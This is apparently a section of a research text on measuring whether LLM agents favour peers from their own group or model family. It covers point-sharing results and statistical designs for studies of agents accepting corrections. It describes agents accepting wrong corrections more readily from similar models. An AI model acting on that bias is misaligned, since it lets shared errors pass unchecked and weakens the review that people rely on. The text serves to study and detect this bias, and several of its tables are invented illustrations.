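Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, gave agents something closer to a record, a history of ten rounds in which agents had divided points among themselves. Each agent belonged to one of two groups with arbitrary names. After reading the history, it divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and could keep some for itself. Chen measured favouritism as the points given to the agent's own group member minus the points given to the other group's member.

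In one version of the history, each group consistently favoured its own members. Another version kept this pattern except for the two candidates. The insider had always given the agent 0 to 2 points out of 10, and the outsider had always given it 8 to 10.

| Model | Each group favours its own | Same, but this insider is stingy and this outsider generous |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | −8.85 |
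| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | −7.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | −4.02 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | −1.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | −0.24 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.56 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 4.31 |

Of the 15 OpenAI models, 11 gave more to the generous outsider than to the stingy insider, while the four smallest favoured the insider. The history mentioned the candidates' groups, but the final question didn't. When Chen added the group labels to the question, some mid-sized models switched to favouring the insider despite the candidates' records. GPT-4.1 moved from −1.6 to +0.5 and GPT-4o from −1.3 to +1.4.

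When the history showed everyone dividing points equally, favouritism fell to between 0 and 1.6 points in every model. Every model favoured the other group when the history showed the agent's own group doing so. The agents seem to have learned how groups behave from the history, and they show little sign of a fixed attachment to their own group.

Among the models that responded to a group label alone, the label produced a typical gap of about 6 points when agents could not keep any points, and so lost nothing by giving, but about 2 when they could keep points. An experiment on corrections should therefore make wrong decisions hurt the receiver's performance on its task, or it may exaggerate the effect of labels.

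But sharing points differs from accepting a correction. An agent may return another agent's generosity without believing that agent is right about anything, and a generous reviewer can be bad at finding bugs.

No published study of corrections appears to have varied both a peer's learned record and its likeness to the receiver. Experiments on learning from histories varied the record but not the likeness. Soffer and colleagues set a safety credential against group membership, but the credential was a label, not a learned record. Lei and colleagues varied which of two peers was right, but the receiver had no record of either. The rest of this section describes how to analyse an experiment that varies both record and likeness.

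### Separating the effects with a regression

A regression can estimate the effects of record and likeness together:

P(accept) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂L + β₃(R × L)

R is 1 if the reviewer has a good record and 0 if it has a poor one. L is 1 if the reviewer is like the receiver and 0 if it isn't. If a changed answer counts as an accepted correction, the results of the original experiment by Marks and colleagues show what the coefficients mean.

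| Coefficient | Meaning | Value in points |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Acceptance of an unlike source with a poor record | 42 |
| β₁ | Extra acceptance that an unlike source gets for a good record | 58 − 42 = 16 |
| β₂ | Extra acceptance that a source with a poor record gets for likeness | 57 − 42 = 15 |
| β₃ | Change in the effect of likeness when the record is good | 62 − 58 − 15 = −11 |

β₁ − β₂ gives the most informative comparison, between a reliable source unlike the receiver and an unreliable source like it. The difference favoured the reliable source by only 1 point in the original experiment and by 7 points in the repeat. The negative β₃ means that likeness helped the unreliable source much more than the reliable one. This effect was barely significant in the original experiment and close to zero in the repeat, so it may have been due to chance.

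If equal records justify equal acceptance, β₂ measures the coding agent's favouritism towards reviewers with a poor record, and β₂ + β₃ measures its favouritism towards those with a good one. If the experiment uses records of several lengths and success rates, R can be the beta score instead of 0 or 1. Researchers usually fit a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of acceptance and so can't give probabilities below 0 or above 1. They should still report percentages, because an interaction can look large in log-odds and small in percentages, or the reverse.

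The choice of R also affects what β₂ measures. If R is the reviewer's actual record, β₂ includes the effects of both false beliefs about similar reviewers and a lower standard for them. If R is the receiver's own estimate of each reviewer's reliability, β₁ captures the effect of false beliefs, and β₂ is closer to measuring the lower standard alone. This separation only works if the agent reports the estimate it actually uses.

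### Judging well and being easily persuaded

A receiver may accept more corrections from its own model family because it is better at telling which of them are right, or because it accepts them more readily whether or not they are right. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates these two explanations. It assumes that corrections vary in how convincing they look to the receiver, that right ones look more convincing on average, and that the receiver accepts every correction that looks convincing enough to pass some threshold.

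The calculation uses the share of right corrections accepted (H) and the share of wrong corrections accepted (F). If every receiver's first answer was either right or contradicted by a right correction, H is Receptivity and F is the share of right answers replaced by wrong corrections. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is 0.84.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

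criterion = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A higher d′ means that the receiver is better at telling right corrections from wrong ones. A lower criterion means that it accepts corrections more readily. The following data are invented:

| Corrections from | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The receiver's own family | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Other families | 65% | 25% | 1.06 | 0.14 |

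The receiver tells right corrections from wrong ones almost equally well whether they come from its own model family or another, but it accepts those from its own family more readily. If half of the corrections are right, it makes the correct decision 70 percent of the time in both cases, so measuring only accuracy would not reveal this difference.

If the receiver knows that both kinds of peer are right half the time, the theory implies that it accepts a correction from its own family when the correction is at least about 42 percent likely to be right. For corrections from other peers, it requires about 54 percent. This is favouritism, because the same standard should apply to both.

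The conclusion depends on how accurate the receiver believes each family to be. It would produce the same data if it believed that its own family was right 58 percent of the time and other families 46 percent, and accepted any correction it thought more likely right than wrong. The experiment must therefore keep the true rates equal and make sure the receiver knows them.

### The number of trials

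Suppose the receiver accepts 50 percent of wrong corrections from unlike peers and 58 percent from like ones. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of trials needed with each kind of peer is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.58 × 0.42] / 0.08²

which is about 600. With two records, two kinds of peer, and right and wrong corrections, there are eight combinations, so the whole experiment needs about 4,800 trials. Detecting an 8-point interaction takes about 1,200 trials per combination, because it is a difference between two differences and random variation in all four rates affects it. A difference of 4 points instead of 8 would take about four times as many trials.

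These numbers assume independent trials, and repeated runs on the same bug provide less evidence than runs on different bugs. Large effects take far fewer trials to detect. *The Quiet Bundling* used 125 runs per condition, on 25 tasks, which was more than enough to distinguish 88 percent from 16 percent.

### Checking whether accepted corrections were right

The economist Gary Becker proposed another way to look for discrimination, called the outcome test. If a bank holds one group of loan applicants to a higher standard, those it approves should repay more often than other borrowers. Similarly, if a receiver holds models from its own family to a lower standard, the corrections it accepts from them should turn out right less often than those it accepts from other models.

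The invented data fit this pattern. The receiver gets 100 right and 100 wrong corrections from each kind of peer. It accepts 80 right and 40 wrong ones from its own family, so 67 percent of the corrections it accepts from them are right. It accepts 65 right and 25 wrong ones from other families, so 72 percent of those it accepts are right. A developer could do this calculation from ordinary logs if later tests showed which corrections were right.

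But the test compares the average accuracy of accepted corrections, whereas a standard affects only borderline cases. Suppose the receiver accepts any correction that is at least 50 percent likely to be right. Of the corrections it accepts from other families, 80 percent are clear cases that are 95 percent likely to be right, and 20 percent are doubtful ones that are 55 percent likely to be right. For its own family, the proportions are reversed. The accepted corrections are then right 87 percent of the time for other families and 63 percent for its own, so the receiver seems to favour its own family even though it applied the same standard to both.

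Economists call this problem inframarginality, because most accepted cases lie well inside the margin, the point where the standard makes a difference. It can also hide favouritism if similar peers send mostly clear cases. An experiment avoids the problem by presenting the same corrections under every peer's name, so that every peer has the same proportion of clear and doubtful cases.

### Shared errors that look like favouritism

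When the corrections actually come from the peers, shared errors can produce the pattern in the invented data even if the receiver ignores names. A reviewer built on X tends to suggest answers that an X receiver already rates as plausible. The receiver therefore accepts more of that reviewer's corrections, both right and wrong, which looks like a lower threshold for its own family.

Using the same texts under every name removes this effect, but the experiment then no longer tests how the receiver treats corrections its own model would write. To study those, the researcher can ask the receiver for the probability of each possible answer before it sees the correction, and add the probability it gave the proposed answer to the regression. Any remaining effect of likeness is then harder to explain by shared beliefs about the answer, although familiar wording could still contribute.

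The record must also show how often the peer was right when it disagreed with the receiver, rather than how often it was right overall. A peer that is more accurate than the receiver is right in a larger share of their disputes if it shares the receiver's errors. A record of past disputes already includes this advantage, so if two peers were each right in 16 of 20 disputes, the receiver has no further reason to prefer the one that shares its mistakes.

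Reviewers should also send their corrections one at a time. If several copies of a model object together, the receiver may sensibly give them less weight because they share errors, and this could cancel out real favouritism in the results.

### Beliefs that fade and tastes that don't

Even when two peers have equal records and send identical corrections, the receiver may favor the one from its own model family because it started with a belief, or prior, that such models are more reliable. After a short record, this prior would have much the same effect as a preference for similar peers. A longer record can distinguish the two, since evidence should gradually outweigh a prior but has no effect on a preference.

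Suppose the receiver starts as if it had already seen 8 right and 2 wrong corrections from a peer from its own model family, but 5 right and 5 wrong from any other peer. Both kinds of peer then turn out to be right 60 percent of the time.

| Past corrections seen from each peer | Estimate for own family | Estimate for other family | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% | 30 |
| 10 | 70% | 55% | 15 |
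| 50 | 63% | 58% | 5 |
| 200 | 61% | 60% | 1.4 |

If the receiver's favouritism comes from a prior about reliability, the gap in acceptance should shrink roughly as the gap in its estimates does. If it comes from a taste, a receiver that requires less certainty from its own family should still do so after 200 corrections. The researcher can test this by randomly varying the length of the record and adding the interaction between likeness and length to the regression. The interaction coefficient should be negative if the cause is a prior and roughly zero if it is a taste.

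Chen varied the length of the history from 0 to 20 rounds, and for most models favouritism grew with length. In those histories, groups usually favoured their own members, so a longer history gave agents more reason to expect favouritism. The result therefore doesn't show that agents prefer similar peers because they are similar. Testing for that preference requires histories in which similar and dissimilar peers perform equally well.

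A gap that doesn't shrink could still have other causes. The receiver may not use records at all, which the researcher can rule out by checking that β₁ is positive and larger for longer records. Or the receiver's prior may be very strong. If it started with the equivalent of 800 right and 200 wrong corrections for its own family, and 500 of each for others, the gap would only shrink from 30 points to 25 after 200 real corrections.

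The hardest case to detect is a receiver that reads the record unfairly, like the children who excused the woman with the familiar accent. If the receiver counts only half of the errors made by its own family, a peer from that family that is right 60 percent of the time will seem right 75 percent of the time, however long the record is. The researcher can check for this by asking the receiver to estimate each peer's reliability, or prevent it by having software count the errors and show the receiver only the totals. If the gap disappears when the receiver sees the totals, the receiver had misread the record. If the gap remains and the receiver's estimates match the totals, the receiver is most likely holding its own family to a lower standard.
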